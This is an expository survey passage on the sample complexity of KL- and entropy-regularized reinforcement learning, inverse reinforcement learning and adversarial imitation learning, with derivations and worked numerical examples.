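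V*₁(s₁) − V₁^π(s₁) = τ · E_π[Σₕ KL(πₕ(· | sₕ) ‖ π*ₕ(· | sₕ))]

The average is over the trajectories of π itself. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this performance identity to *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020). The expected sum is also the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over trajectories, because the transition probabilities cancel. Renard and colleagues used the discounted version to turn an expert's shortfall into a distance between policies.

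### From errors in value to errors in policy

A learner does not know Q*, so it acts on an estimate Q̂. Let π̂ be the Gibbs policy for Q̂, and write F(Q) = τ log Σₐ π^ref(a)e^(Q(a)/τ) for the smooth maximum in a given state. Inserting the two Gibbs formulas into the KL divergence gives

τ KL(π̂ ‖ π*) = F(Q*) − F(Q̂) − Σₐ π̂(a)[Q*(a) − Q̂(a)]

The derivative of F with respect to Q(a) is the probability of action a under the Gibbs policy. The last sum is therefore the first-order change in F between Q̂ and Q*, and subtracting it leaves only the effect of curvature. The second derivative of F along the line from Q̂ to Q* is the variance of the errors across actions, divided by τ. If no error exceeds e in absolute value, this variance is at most e², so the cost in that state is at most e²/(2τ). By the performance identity,

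V*₁(s₁) − V₁^π̂(s₁) ≤ (1/(2τ)) · E_π̂[Σₕ max over a of (Q̂ₕ(sₕ, a) − Q*ₕ(sₕ, a))²]

Without a penalty, the learner takes the action with the highest estimated value. If it overestimates one action's value by e and underestimates another's by e, it can lose almost 2e in a single step. The loss is linear in the error because the unpenalized objective is linear in the action probabilities, and a tiny error can make the learner switch actions. The penalized objective has a smooth peak, and small departures from that peak lower the objective very little.

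After n samples, the error in an estimated value is typically of order 1/√n. A greedy policy can lose an amount of that order, while the Gibbs policy loses at most the squared error divided by τ, which is of order 1/(τn).

### Two actions with nearly equal rewards

In a single-step example with two actions and a uniform reference policy, the first action earns 0.50 and the second earns 0.41, but the learner believes the second earns 0.51. The table gives the probability of the first action under the optimal policy and under the learner's policy, and the learner's shortfall on the penalized objective.

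| τ | Optimal policy | Learner's policy | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.495 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.711 | 0.475 | 0.012 |
| 0.02 | 0.989 | 0.378 | 0.043 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.269 | 0.060 |
| no penalty | 1 | 0 | 0.090 |

With τ = 0.5, an error of 0.1 in one reward causes a shortfall of only 0.0025. Without the penalty the shortfall is 0.09, and it would be almost 0.1 if the true rewards differed by slightly less than 0.1. With the penalty, however, even the optimal policy takes the worse action 45 percent of the time. Staying near the reference lowers its plain reward by 0.041, which the shortfall in the table does not include.

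For an error of e in one of two actions, the variance is at most e²/4, so the curvature bound becomes e²/(8τ), which closely matches the first two rows. At τ = 0.01 the bound is 0.125, more than a greedy learner could lose from the error, so the quadratic bound no longer helps. The penalty's advantage fades as τ shrinks to the size of the error and disappears when τ is much smaller.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) located this transition for a learner that repeatedly chooses among m actions with noisy rewards. Over T rounds, the learner's total penalized shortfall is of order m(log T)²/τ if τ is at least √(m/T), and of order √(mT) if τ is smaller. The paper also proved nearly matching lower bounds for both cases. The threshold √(m/T) is roughly the error in estimating one action's average reward from T/m observations. With 10 actions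 and 100,000 rounds, it is 0.01.

### Entropy-regularized planning

Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, were the first to turn this curvature into a fast rate for a learner that has to explore an unknown environment. They began with a task that has no reward, in which the learner makes its trajectories as unpredictable as possible. The best policy for this task solves the soft Bellman equations with τ = 1 and the entropy of the next state in place of the reward. Their method, RL-Explore-Ent, also works for any other reward function and any τ:

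1. For each state and step, train a set of policies with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step.
2. Collect trajectories with a random mixture of all these policies, and use them to estimate the transition probabilities.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equations in the estimated model.

The first step ensures that the data cover every state the learner can reach with reasonable probability. This coverage is needed because the bound on the shortfall depends on the largest error over all actions, including those the final policy rarely takes. For a shortfall of ε, the Q-values only need to be accurate to order √(τε), ignoring factors of H, and averaging achieves this accuracy with order 1/(τε) samples.

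In a tabular problem, the full bound is of order H⁸|S|⁴|A|/(τε) episodes. A simpler method from the same paper, UCBVI-Ent, needs on the order of H³|S||A|/ε² episodes for the same penalized objective when ε is small. Ignoring constants, with 10 states, 10 steps and τ = 0.5, the first bound is smaller only when ε is below 5 × 10⁻⁹. The theorem therefore shows that a fast rate is possible, but does not make it useful in practice.

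*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), by most of the same group, reduced the bound to H⁵|S|²|A|/(τε), which moves the break-even point in the example to 0.0005. Its new algorithm, UCBVI-Ent+, drops the separate exploration phase. It follows an optimistic Gibbs policy, but in most episodes it picks one step at random and takes the action with the most uncertain value at that step. These deviations again control the largest error over all actions.

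Neither result contradicts the known lower bound of order 1/ε² for unpenalized reinforcement learning. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that a learner using the penalized problem to solve the unpenalized one would have to shrink τ along with ε.

### Logarithmic regret with general function classes

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for detours and extended the fast rate to general function classes. In each episode, their algorithm KL-LSVI-UCB works backward from the last step:

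1. Fit a function f̂ₕ by least squares to the data from all past episodes, using the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state as the target.
2. Add a bonus bₕ(s, a) to obtain an optimistic estimate Q̂ₕ.
3. Calculate the smooth maximum of Q̂ₕ, which serves as the estimated value for step h − 1, and the Gibbs policy for Q̂ₕ.

The learner then runs these Gibbs policies for one episode. The bonus is β times the square root of the ratio that defines the generalized eluder dimension, capped at 1, and β² is on the order of the log of the covering number. The analysis assumes that the function class contains Q* and satisfies Bellman completeness, with the smooth maximum replacing the ordinary one.

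The standard analysis of such a method, like that of online apprenticeship learning, bounds the shortfall in each episode by how much the algorithm overestimates the value of its own policy. This overestimate is at most twice the sum of the bonuses along the policy's trajectory. Over K episodes, the bonuses can add up to √K times the square root of the sum of their squares, which leads to regret of order √K. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier work on KL-penalized learning obtained slow rates because it discarded the KL terms at this point in the analysis.

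Keeping those terms makes the shortfall quadratic, but there is an obstacle. The curvature argument involves the variance of the errors under policies that lie between π* and π̂, while the learner only has data from the policies it has run. Optimism resolves this. If every Q̂(a) is at least Q*(a), moving from Q* to Q̂ shifts probability toward the actions with the largest overestimates. The average squared error is therefore largest under π̂, the policy that the learner runs. The cost at each step is then at most

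(1/τ) · E_π̂[(Q̂ₕ(sₕ, aₕ) − Q*ₕ(sₕ, aₕ))²]

This bound can fail if the learner underestimates an action's reward. Suppose two actions both earn 1, the reference is uniform and τ = 0.1, but the learner estimates that the second action earns 0. It takes that action about once in 22,000 episodes, so its average squared error divided by τ is only 0.00045, while its actual shortfall is 0.069. It also rarely collects the data that would correct the estimate. If the learner overestimates an action's reward, it takes that action more often, and the resulting data reduce the error.

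The rest of the proof relates the error in Q̂ₕ to the bonuses. The error at step h is at most the expected sum of the one-step fitting errors from h to H, each of which is at most twice the bonus. Squaring a sum of up to H terms costs a factor of H, and each step's error counts toward up to H different sums. The total regret over K episodes is therefore at most

(4H²/τ) · Σₖ Σₕ E[bₖ,ₕ(sₕ, aₕ)²]

For each step, the squared bonuses sum to at most order β² times the generalized eluder dimension. Up to constants, the regret is at most H² · d · log 𝒩/τ, where d is the sum of the eluder dimensions over the H steps, and 𝒩 measures the size of the function classes, including the class of possible bonuses. For linear functions, this bound depends on the number of episodes, K, only through logarithms. Dividing it by K bounds the average shortfall, so a policy drawn at random from the K policies comes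 within ε of the penalized optimum after order 1/ε episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

To see the effect of the squares, suppose a one-step problem has squared bonuses that sum to 100, and τ = 0.5. After 10,000 episodes, the standard argument bounds the average shortfall by 0.2 and the new argument bounds it by 0.08. After a million episodes, the bounds are 0.02 and 0.0008 if the sum stays at 100, though in practice it would grow slightly.

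These bounds assume optimal Q-values between 0 and 1. Multiplying both the rewards and τ by H multiplies the regret by H, while multiplying only the rewards by H increases the bound by a factor of H². The theorem also covers only a single fixed reward, whereas an adversarial learner faces a new one in every episode. Zhou and colleagues later adapted the planner to changing rewards.

When a learner has a fixed dataset and cannot run episodes, underestimating values plays the role that overestimating them plays for a learner that can. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, proved a fast rate without any bonus, but their bound contains the factor e^(H(H+1)/τ), which is about 10⁹⁵ with H = 10 steps and τ = 0.5. Subtracting a bonus to make the learner underestimate values removes this factor. The average squared error is then largest under the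 optimal policy, whose behavior the dataset has to cover anyway.

### A reference cloned from demonstrations

All these results allow any reference policy. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* uses a policy π^BC that the learner first clones from N expert demonstrations. The learner then runs episodes with observed rewards, with a KL penalty for departing from π^BC.

In a tabular problem, cloning requires a small adjustment, since a policy that rules out an action the expert sometimes takes has an infinite KL divergence. The cloned policy therefore adds one imaginary observation of every action:

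πₕ^BC(a | s) = (nₕ(s, a) + 1)/(nₕ(s) + |A|)

Here nₕ(s, a) and nₕ(s) are the number of times the pair (s, a) and the state s appear at step h in the demonstrations. If there are four actions and the expert took the same one on all three recorded visits to a state, the cloned policy takes that action with probability 4/7 and each of the others with probability 1/7.

The trajectory KL divergence of the expert from this policy, KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC), is the expected sum of the KL divergences between their action probabilities along the expert's trajectories. With high probability, it is at most of order |S||A|H/N, even if the expert is stochastic. No method can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors. If the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities is linear in d features, up to normalization, d replaces |S||A| in the leading term.

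This fast rate is consistent with the slow rate for the imitation gap of a stochastic expert. Action frequencies that are off by order 1/√N produce a KL divergence of order 1/N, and going back from the divergence to a difference in return requires a square root. The penalized objective avoids the square root because it contains the divergence itself. Suppose the second phase ends with a policy π̂ within ε of the penalized optimum. The expert's own policy is one of the candidates, and its penalized value is V(π^E) − τ KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC). The penalty can only lower the value of π̂, so

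V(π̂) ≥ V(π^E) − τ KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC) − ε

where V is the ordinary value without a penalty. This guarantee applies to the true reward because the reference is already close to a good policy, so the expert pays only a small penalty.

More demonstrations make the divergence smaller, which permits a larger τ. Choosing τ of order Nε/(|S||A|H) keeps the penalty term at order ε. Inserting this into the bound for UCBVI-Ent+ gives

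K of order H⁶|S|³|A|²/(Nε²)

so twice as many demonstrations halve the number of episodes. Without demonstrations, the best possible number is of order H³|S||A|/ε². With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and ignoring constants, the bound with demonstrations is smaller only if N exceeds 400,000. By the earlier formula for a deterministic expert, cloning alone would then come within 0.0025 of the expert's return. For such experts, the second phase therefore offers a provable benefit only at very high accuracy, or if the expert itself leaves room for improvement.

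The learner also needs to know the reward. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* replaces this requirement with human comparisons between pairs of trajectories that the cloned policy generates. The learner estimates a reward from the comparisons, then runs the penalized phase without observing any rewards. With at least order |S||A|/ε comparisons and H²|S||A|/ε demonstrations, the bound on the number of episodes stays the same, up to logarithms and a constant that depends on how reliably the comparisons reflect the reward.

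## Fast rates in the number of demonstrations from entropy regularization (2025 to 2026)

The same curvature that reduces the number of episodes needed can also reduce the number of demonstrations. To study demonstrations on their own, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the learner knows the environment and can compute the best policy for any reward, so the results don't depend on the number of episodes K. The learner looks for a reward that explains the expert's behavior, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, and then follows the best policy for that reward.

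An entropy bonus of weight τ makes this best policy unique. Let Ent(π) be the expected entropy of a policy's action probabilities, summed over the H steps. The best value under a reward r is then

J(r) = max over π of [V(π; r) + τ · Ent(π)]

and the learner picks the r in the reward class R that minimizes

L̂(r) = J(r) − average total reward of the N demonstrations under r

This is the adversarial game again, with a policy player that gives its best response to every reward. The loss is small if the demonstrations score almost as well as that response. The best response to r, called the soft-optimal policy and written πᵣ, is the Gibbs policy from the previous section with a uniform reference. L(r) is the same loss with the expert's true expected reward in place of the average over the demonstrations.

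### The loss as a likelihood

The soft Bellman equations express the log-probability of each action through the reward and the soft-optimal values Vₕ:

−τ log πᵣ(aₕ | sₕ) = Vₕ(sₕ) − rₕ(sₕ, aₕ) − E[Vₕ₊₁(s′)]

where E averages over the next state s′. Adding up the steps of a trajectory from a fixed starting state gives

−τ Σₕ log πᵣ(aₕ | sₕ) = J(r) − Σₕ rₕ(sₕ, aₕ) + Σₕ [Vₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) − E[Vₕ₊₁(s′)]]

The left side is τ times the logarithmic loss that behavior cloning minimizes. The first two terms on the right are the trajectory's contribution to L̂(r). The last sum is a residual that measures the expert's luck, meaning how much better the states it reached were than those it could expect to reach.

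With infinitely many demonstrations, the residual from random transitions averages to zero whatever policy the expert follows, so minimizing the min-max loss is the same as maximum likelihood over the soft-optimal policies for R. On a finite dataset, the two are also the same if the dynamics are deterministic, because the residual is then zero on every trajectory. They generally differ if the dynamics are random.

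Conversely, cloning over a class of policies with bounded log-probabilities is a special case of the min-max problem. For any policy p in the class, the reward τ log pₕ(a | s) has p as its soft-optimal policy and makes all the values Vₕ zero. These rewards therefore require no planning and leave no residual, even in a random environment.

The likelihood also shows which error the loss controls. With unlimited data,

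L(r) = τ · [KL_traj(π^E ‖ πᵣ) + Ent(π^E)]

and the expert's entropy does not depend on r. Minimizing L therefore minimizes the trajectory KL divergence of the expert from the learner.

### Why the likelihood problem can be nonconvex

For any fixed policy, the payoff in the min-max problem is linear in the reward. L̂ is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies, so it is convex. The residual is not convex in general, and adding it can make the likelihood problem non-convex.

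The paper proves this with a two-step example in which τ = 1. The agent starts in state x. Action a takes it to state y, and action b takes it to x or y with equal probability. At the second step, action a has reward θₓ in state x and θᵧ in state y, and action b has reward 0. In the only demonstration, the expert takes action b, reaches y and then takes action a.

| Reward (θₓ, θᵧ) | Min-max loss | Residual | Logarithmic loss |
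| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The logarithmic loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so a method that only ever decreases the loss could get stuck on the wrong side of this ridge. The min-max loss has no ridges, so a learner with a good planner can minimize it reliably.

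### How curvature produces the fast rate

The main theorem covers linear rewards, rₕ(s, a) = θ · φₕ(s, a), with d known features and a parameter vector θ of bounded length. Let φ^E be the expert's expected feature totals over an episode, and φ̂^E their average over the demonstrations. Then

L̂(θ) = L(θ) − θ · (φ̂^E − φ^E)

Chance errors in the demonstrations tilt the loss without changing its curvature.

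Suppose there is one feature, and L is a parabola with second derivative c and its minimum at θ⋆. A tilt of Δ moves the minimum by Δ/c, which raises the true loss by (c/2)(Δ/c)² = Δ²/(2c). Since Δ is the error of an average over N demonstrations, it is of order 1/√N, so the extra loss is of order 1/N.

With several features, the Hessian M, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ⋆, replaces c. The expected value of Δ²/c becomes d_eff/N, where

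d_eff = trace(Σ M⁻¹)

is the effective dimension and Σ is the covariance matrix of the expert's feature totals. It compares how much each combination of features varies between demonstrations with how sharply the loss curves in that direction.

The real loss is not a parabola, so its curvature varies, and the argument fails if the curvature falls close to zero a short distance from θ⋆. A property called pseudo-self-concordance rules this out. Each direction in which θ can change corresponds to a combination of features, which can be treated as a reward. Let Z be the sum, over an episode, of how much better each action is under this reward than the policy's average action in the same state. The second derivative of J in this direction is E[Z²]/τ, and the third derivative is E[Z³]/τ². If |Z| never exceeds B, the third derivative is at most B/τ times the second. Moving θ by a distance x can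 then change the curvature by a factor of at most e^(Bx/τ), so within a distance of τ/B the factor is at most e.

### The theorem and its sample-size condition

Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of M, which measures the curvature in the flattest direction, and let B_φ bound the length of the feature totals. If λ is positive and, up to constants,

N ≥ (B/(τλ)) · log(1/δ) · max{B · d_eff/τ, B_φ}

then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate θ̂ satisfies, again up to constants,

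(θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀ M (θ̂ − θ⋆) ≤ d_eff · log(1/δ)/N + B_φ² log²(1/δ)/(λN²)

The trajectory KL divergence of the expert from the learner exceeds the smallest value possible in the reward class by at most the same bound divided by τ. The theorem allows infinite state and action spaces and does not require the expert to be soft-optimal for any reward in R.

The condition on N keeps θ̂ in the region where the curvature has changed little. A second version of the theorem holds for every N, but its KL bound is larger by a factor of up to 1 + 2B·B_θ/τ, where B_θ is the largest permitted length of θ.

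If the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in R and the dynamics are deterministic, d_eff equals τd. The leading term of the KL bound is then d · log(1/δ)/N, which contains neither τ nor the horizon. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound on the parameter error here. Even if the learner knows θ up to an arbitrarily small neighborhood, for large enough N any estimator has a squared error of at least order τd/N with probability at least 1/2 for some expert in that neighborhood.

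If the expert is deterministic, more demonstrations cannot fully remove the KL error, because a soft-optimal policy for a bounded reward gives every action a positive probability. The fast rate from entropy regularization has a different origin from the fast rate of behavioral cloning for deterministic experts.

### A softmax expert with two actions

In a one-step problem, suppose the first action earns θ = 0.693 and the second earns nothing. With τ = 0.5, the soft-optimal expert takes the first action with probability e^(θ/τ)/(1 + e^(θ/τ)) = 0.8. If a share p̂ of the demonstrations show the first action, the loss is

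L̂(θ) = τ log(1 + e^(θ/τ)) − θp̂

Its minimum is at the reward θ̂ = τ log(p̂/(1 − p̂)), whose soft-optimal policy takes the first action with probability p̂. In the table, p̂ is one standard deviation below 0.8.

| Demonstrations | p̂ | Error in probability | Error in θ | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.117 | 0.0046 |
| 10,000 | 0.796 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.00005 |
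| 1,000,000 | 0.7996 | 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 0.0000005 |

With 100 times as many demonstrations, the KL divergence falls by a factor of 100, but the errors in the probability and the reward fall only by a factor of 10. The theorem's parameter bound has the fast rate only because it applies to the squared error.

In this example, the curvature is p(1 − p)/τ, where p is the probability of the first action. Up to constants, the condition on N becomes N ≥ log(1/δ)/(p(1 − p)), which means the demonstrations must include the rarer action a few times. With θ fixed, lowering τ makes that action exponentially rarer. The factor 1/(p(1 − p)) is about 6 for τ = 0.5, 1,000 for τ = 0.1 and a million for τ = 0.05. If the demonstrations never include the second action, θ̂ is the largest value the class allows. The entropy weight cancels from the leading term of the rate, but it can still determine how many demonstrations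 the learner needs before that rate applies.

### The cost of luck

The effective dimension of the min-max problem is larger when the environment is random. If the expert is soft-optimal in the class, this dimension is τd plus a term for the variance that the transitions add to the feature totals. In general, it can be as large as B_φ²/λ.

In a greenhouse example, opening the vents adds one unit to the harvest. The weather afterwards is sunny with probability 1/2, which adds ten units. The reward is θ per unit, and the expert opens the vents with probability 0.8. The expert's choice contributes 0.16 to the variance of the harvest and the weather contributes 25, so d_eff is about 157τ, compared with τ without the weather. Reaching a given KL divergence therefore takes about 157 times as many demonstrations.

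Like MB-AIL, the learner matches an average that includes the weather. If the demonstrations include slightly more sunny days than expected, raising the average by 0.1, the learner matches the higher average by opening the vents with probability 0.9. Maximum likelihood avoids this error because, like cloning, it compares only actions.

For an expert who is soft-optimal in the class, the likelihood problem has effective dimension d even in a random environment, while the comparable quantity for the min-max problem is d_eff/τ. The likelihood objective is therefore more accurate, but it may be nonconvex. The paper leaves open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical in random environments, even small tabular ones. If only the starting state is random, the planner can make the two objectives equal by using the recorded starting states in place of the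 true starting distribution.

### What changed from the earlier slow rate

Two years earlier, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proved a slow rate for a tabular, discounted version of the problem. Its method needs order 1/ε² demonstrations to find a reward under which the expert is within ε of the regularized optimum. The expert's gap from that optimum equals τ times a KL divergence of the expert from the soft-optimal policy, so the newer theorem bounds the same kind of error. It reduces the number of demonstrations to order 1/ε when the reward class contains a reward that explains the expert.

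In their 2024 analysis, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also tried to recover rewards that remain useful when the dynamics change. To do this, they assumed that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability. For rewards of at most 1, their guarantee for a reward learned from two experts in different environments contains the factor e^(2H_γ/τ), where H_γ = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. This factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷ when H_γ = 10 and τ = 0.5.

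The newer theorem avoids the assumption about visits by weighting parameter errors with the Hessian, so errors in directions that hardly affect the soft-optimal policy get little weight. This is enough for imitation in the same environment, but those directions may matter in a new one. Some directions have no effect at all, such as adding a constant to every reward at one step. If the features include such directions, λ is zero, and the analysis applies after projecting them out.

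### Recovering one reward out of many

A learner that wants the reward itself has to choose among all the rewards that lead to the same policy. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, made this choice by least squares. In a discounted problem with entropy weight τ, the rewards that explain an expert π^E are exactly those of the form

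r(s, a) = τ log π^E(a | s) + f(s) − γ·E[f(s′)]

for some function f of the state. The canonical reward uses the f that makes the average of r² over the expert's long-run behavior as small as possible. In the two-action example, it is 0.139 for the first action and −0.555 for the second. The difference is still 0.693, and the average under the expert is zero.

In their procedure, the learner first clones the expert with a penalized logarithmic loss. It then replaces π^E with the cloned policy in the formula and projects the result onto the canonical form. An orthogonal projection never increases distances, so the error in the reward is at most the error in τ log π.

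The data are a single long trajectory, so N counts state-action pairs here, and consecutive pairs are dependent. If the policy class has a finite number of parameters and contains the expert, the squared reward error is of order τ² · t_mix/N, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the class. The mixing time t_mix is roughly how long it takes for the state of the process to become nearly independent of where it started. The theorem also requires every policy in the class to give each action at least a fixed minimum probability.

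Without a finite-dimensional class, the rate depends on the smoothness of the expert's soft Q-function. If the state has m dimensions and the Q-function has about β derivatives, Belomestny and colleagues obtain a squared error of order N^(−2β/(2β+m)), up to logarithms. For m = 12 and β = 2 this is N^(−1/4), so halving the squared error takes 16 times as much data. They prove a lower bound of the same order in N for a closely related problem where the learner already knows f. The slow convergence therefore comes from estimating the policy, and settling the choice among equivalent rewards would not remove it.

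These rates assume an exact projection, which requires knowing the dynamics and the expert's long-run behavior. For unknown dynamics, Belomestny and colleagues approximate the transitions with a fixed number of basis functions and use a second expert trajectory to estimate the projection. If the policy class contains the expert, the bound on the unsquared error then has terms of order 1/√N plus an approximation error that shrinks only as the number of basis functions grows. However, more basis functions can increase the constants in the other terms.

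### Compared with cloning

In deterministic environments, the min-max method is cloning restricted to soft-optimal policies, so its fast rate alone is not an advantage over cloning. Foster and colleagues' analysis gives the same order, d/N up to logarithms, for cloning with policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, up to normalization. Their bound is on the squared Hellinger distance, which is never larger than the KL divergence. The min-max method's advantage over cloning, like MB-AIL's, comes from a reward class that is simpler than the policy class. The min-max learner estimates only the d reward weights, and the planner computes the rest. If no reward in the class explains the expert, cloning is the better choice.

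The planner is a strong requirement because it must solve the regularized problem exactly for every candidate reward. The theorem also concerns the exact minimizer of L̂. The usual no-regret players approach the minimum loss only at the slow rate in the number of rounds, though with known dynamics the extra rounds require only more computation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains no experiments, and its fast rate does not extend to neural-network rewards or to a penalty on the reward.

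For ordinary imitation, converting the KL divergence back to lost reward again requires taking a square root. In the two-action example, if the first action earns one point, the points lost equal the probability errors in the table, which fall at the slow rate. The paper's bound on the shortfall for rewards in the class is also of order 1/√N, plus τ times the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies.

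## Penalizing policy and reward together (2026)

The fast rates described so far each apply to either demonstrations or episodes, not both. A KL penalty reduces the number of episodes when the reward is fixed, and an entropy bonus reduces the number of demonstrations when the learner knows the environment. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Dually Regularized AIL, which penalizes both the policy and the reward. It is the first adversarial method with bounds of order 1/ε on the numbers of both demonstrations and episodes, and the bounds also hold for stochastic experts. Here ε measures error in the penalized game, not the imitation gap.

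### The penalized game

Rewards lie between −1 and 1 at each step, and every episode starts in the same state. Let J_r(π) be the expected total reward of π under r, minus τ times the KL divergence of its trajectories from those of the reference policy. The objective is

L(π, r) = J_r(π^E) − J_r(π) − (α/2) Σₕ [ω · E over dₕ^E of rₕ² + (1 − ω) · E over dₕ^π of rₕ²]

The reward player maximizes L over a class R, and the policy player minimizes it over all policies. The last term of L is the quadratic penalty from LS-IQ, whose dual is a chi-squared divergence. J_r(π^E) also includes a KL penalty for the expert, which neither player can change.

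The method returns a policy π̄ and a reward r̄, and the theorem bounds their regularized gap:

max over r in R of L(π̄, r) − min over π of L(π, r̄)

This gap is never negative, and it is zero only if neither player could gain by changing its choice alone.

### The learner's share of the penalty

As in LS-IQ, the quadratic penalty lowers L wherever the learner meets a reward far from zero, so the policy player has a reason to visit such places. For a fixed r, it therefore faces ordinary KL-penalized planning with the shaped reward

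u(s, a) = r(s, a) + (α(1 − ω)/2) · r(s, a)²

and the objective becomes

L(π, r) = J_u(π^E) − J_u(π) − (α/2) Σₕ E over dₕ^E of rₕ²

Al-Hafez and colleagues had handled the squared term with an additional learned value function. Here the planner simply receives u instead of r.

With α = 2 and ω = 1/2, the shaped reward is r + r²/2, so a reward of 1 becomes 1.5 and a reward of −1 becomes −0.5. For larger α, the order of the rewards can change. With α = 8 and ω = 1/2, the shaped reward u is r + 2r², which is 1 at r = −1 but 0 at r = 0, so the planner prefers the action with the lower reward. This cannot happen when the reward player chooses the best response from an unrestricted class, because its rewards never fall below −1/(α(1 − ω)), which is −1/4 here, and u increases with r above that point.

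### One episode of planning

At the start of each episode, the learner plans backward from the last step with KL-LSVI-UCB, using the current shaped reward. At step h, the regression target for a past transition from (s, a) to s′ is uₕ(s, a) + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′), where V̂ₕ₊₁ is the value estimate for the next step. The learner fits a function from a class F to these targets, adds a bonus bₕ(s, a), and clips the sum to [−V_max, V_max]. It then calculates the soft value V̂ₕ and the Gibbs policy from the resulting optimistic estimate Q̂ₕ.

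The learner then runs this policy for one episode and stores the trajectory. V_max is H(1 + α(1 − ω)/2), the largest possible total shaped reward.

The learner can reuse old transitions even though the reward changes between episodes, because where an action leads does not depend on the reward. It only has to recompute the targets, and it never builds a model of the environment.

The bonus, capped at 4V_max, is β times the uncertainty measure used for a fixed reward. In *VOQL*, Agarwal, Jin and Zhang (2022) developed the generalized eluder dimension from a version of this measure that can weight some observations more than others. Dually Regularized AIL weights all observations equally.

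### One step of the reward player

After the episode, the reward player updates its reward by online mirror descent. This method moves against the gradient of the latest loss but charges for the distance it moves. The loss of a reward function r in episode k is the learner's total for r + (α(1 − ω)/2)r² in that episode, minus the demonstrations' average total for r − (αω/2)r². With ĝₖ as the gradient of this loss at the current reward rₖ, the next reward is the r in R that minimizes

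⟨ĝₖ, r⟩ + (αρ/2) · ‖r − rₖ‖²ₖ

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1, and

‖x‖²ₖ = Σₕ [ωk · (average of xₕ² over the demonstrations) + (1 − ω) · (sum of xₕ² over the learner's k episodes)]

The distance therefore gives large weight to reward changes at states and actions that appear often in the data, and no weight to changes at those that never appear. It also matches the penalty, because each episode's loss is quadratic in r and the second derivatives of the first k losses add up to exactly α‖·‖²ₖ. The term that discourages changes to the reward is thus a fraction ρ of the curvature that the losses have accumulated.

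For example, suppose there is one state, one step and two actions, with α = 2 and ω = ρ = 1/2, and the demonstrations show the first action 80 percent of the time. After ten episodes, the learner has taken that action six times, and its current reward is 0.1.

- If the learner took the first action in the tenth episode, the gradient there is 1.1 − 0.72 = 0.38. The charge has a weight of 7, so the reward falls by 0.38/7 to 0.046.
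- If it took the second action instead, the gradient is −0.72 and the reward rises to 0.203.

The learner takes the first action 60 percent of the time, so the average move is slightly upward, toward 0.143, the best reward calculated earlier for these probabilities. After 1,000 episodes with the same proportions, each move is a hundred times smaller.

With ρ = 1, and as long as the limits of −1 and 1 do not matter, each step in such a table would give exactly the best reward against all the episodes so far. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) covers the general form of this connection between mirror descent and follow-the-regularized-leader. The theorem uses ρ = 1/2, which makes the steps twice as long and gives more weight to recent episodes.

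After K episodes, r̄ is the average of the K rewards, and π̄ is the equal mixture of the K policies.

### The theorem

Two factors describe how the strength of the reward penalty affects the bounds:

A = (1 + αω)²/(αω) and B = (1 + α(1 − ω))²/(α(1 − ω))

Let 𝒩(R) be the covering number of the reward class, and let d_R and d_F be the generalized eluder dimensions of R and F, averaged over the steps. 𝒩(F, B) measures the combined size of the function class F and the class of possible bonuses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regularized gap is at most ε if, up to constants and logarithms of H, K and 1/δ,

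- N is of order HA · log 𝒩(R)/ε, and
- K is of order H[A + B(d_R + log 𝒩(R))]/ε + H³V_max² · d_F · log 𝒩(F, B)/(τε).

The weight τ appears only in the planning term, while α and ω mainly affect the reward terms. For fixed α and ω, V_max is of order H, so the planning term is of order H⁵/(τε). KL-LSVI-UCB has the same order when converted to this reward scale, so the changing rewards do not raise the order of the planning term. The covering numbers depend on K and N because the proof uses finer grids for larger samples. For classes with a fixed number of parameters, this adds only logarithmic factors.

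If x = αω, the factor A is x + 2 + 1/x, which has its minimum of 4 at x = 1. The factor B has the same form with x = α(1 − ω). Both factors are smallest at α = 2 and ω = 1/2, where the best unrestricted rewards range from exactly −1 to 1.

Suppose H = 10, τ = 0.5, α = 2 and ω = 1/2, both eluder dimensions are 10, log 𝒩(R) = 20 and log 𝒩(F, B) = 100. Ignoring constants, the method then needs 800/ε demonstrations. The reward player needs 1,240/ε episodes, and planning needs 450 million/ε. Even for ε = 1, compared with a largest possible difference in plain reward of 20, exploring the environment accounts for practically all of the interaction.

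### Why more episodes cannot replace demonstrations

Equivalently, the theorem bounds the regularized gap by a term of order 1/K plus a term of order 1/N. Running more episodes doesn't reduce the second term, because every reward step reuses the same demonstrations. Their sampling errors add up to order K/N over the K episodes, and dividing by K leaves 1/N.

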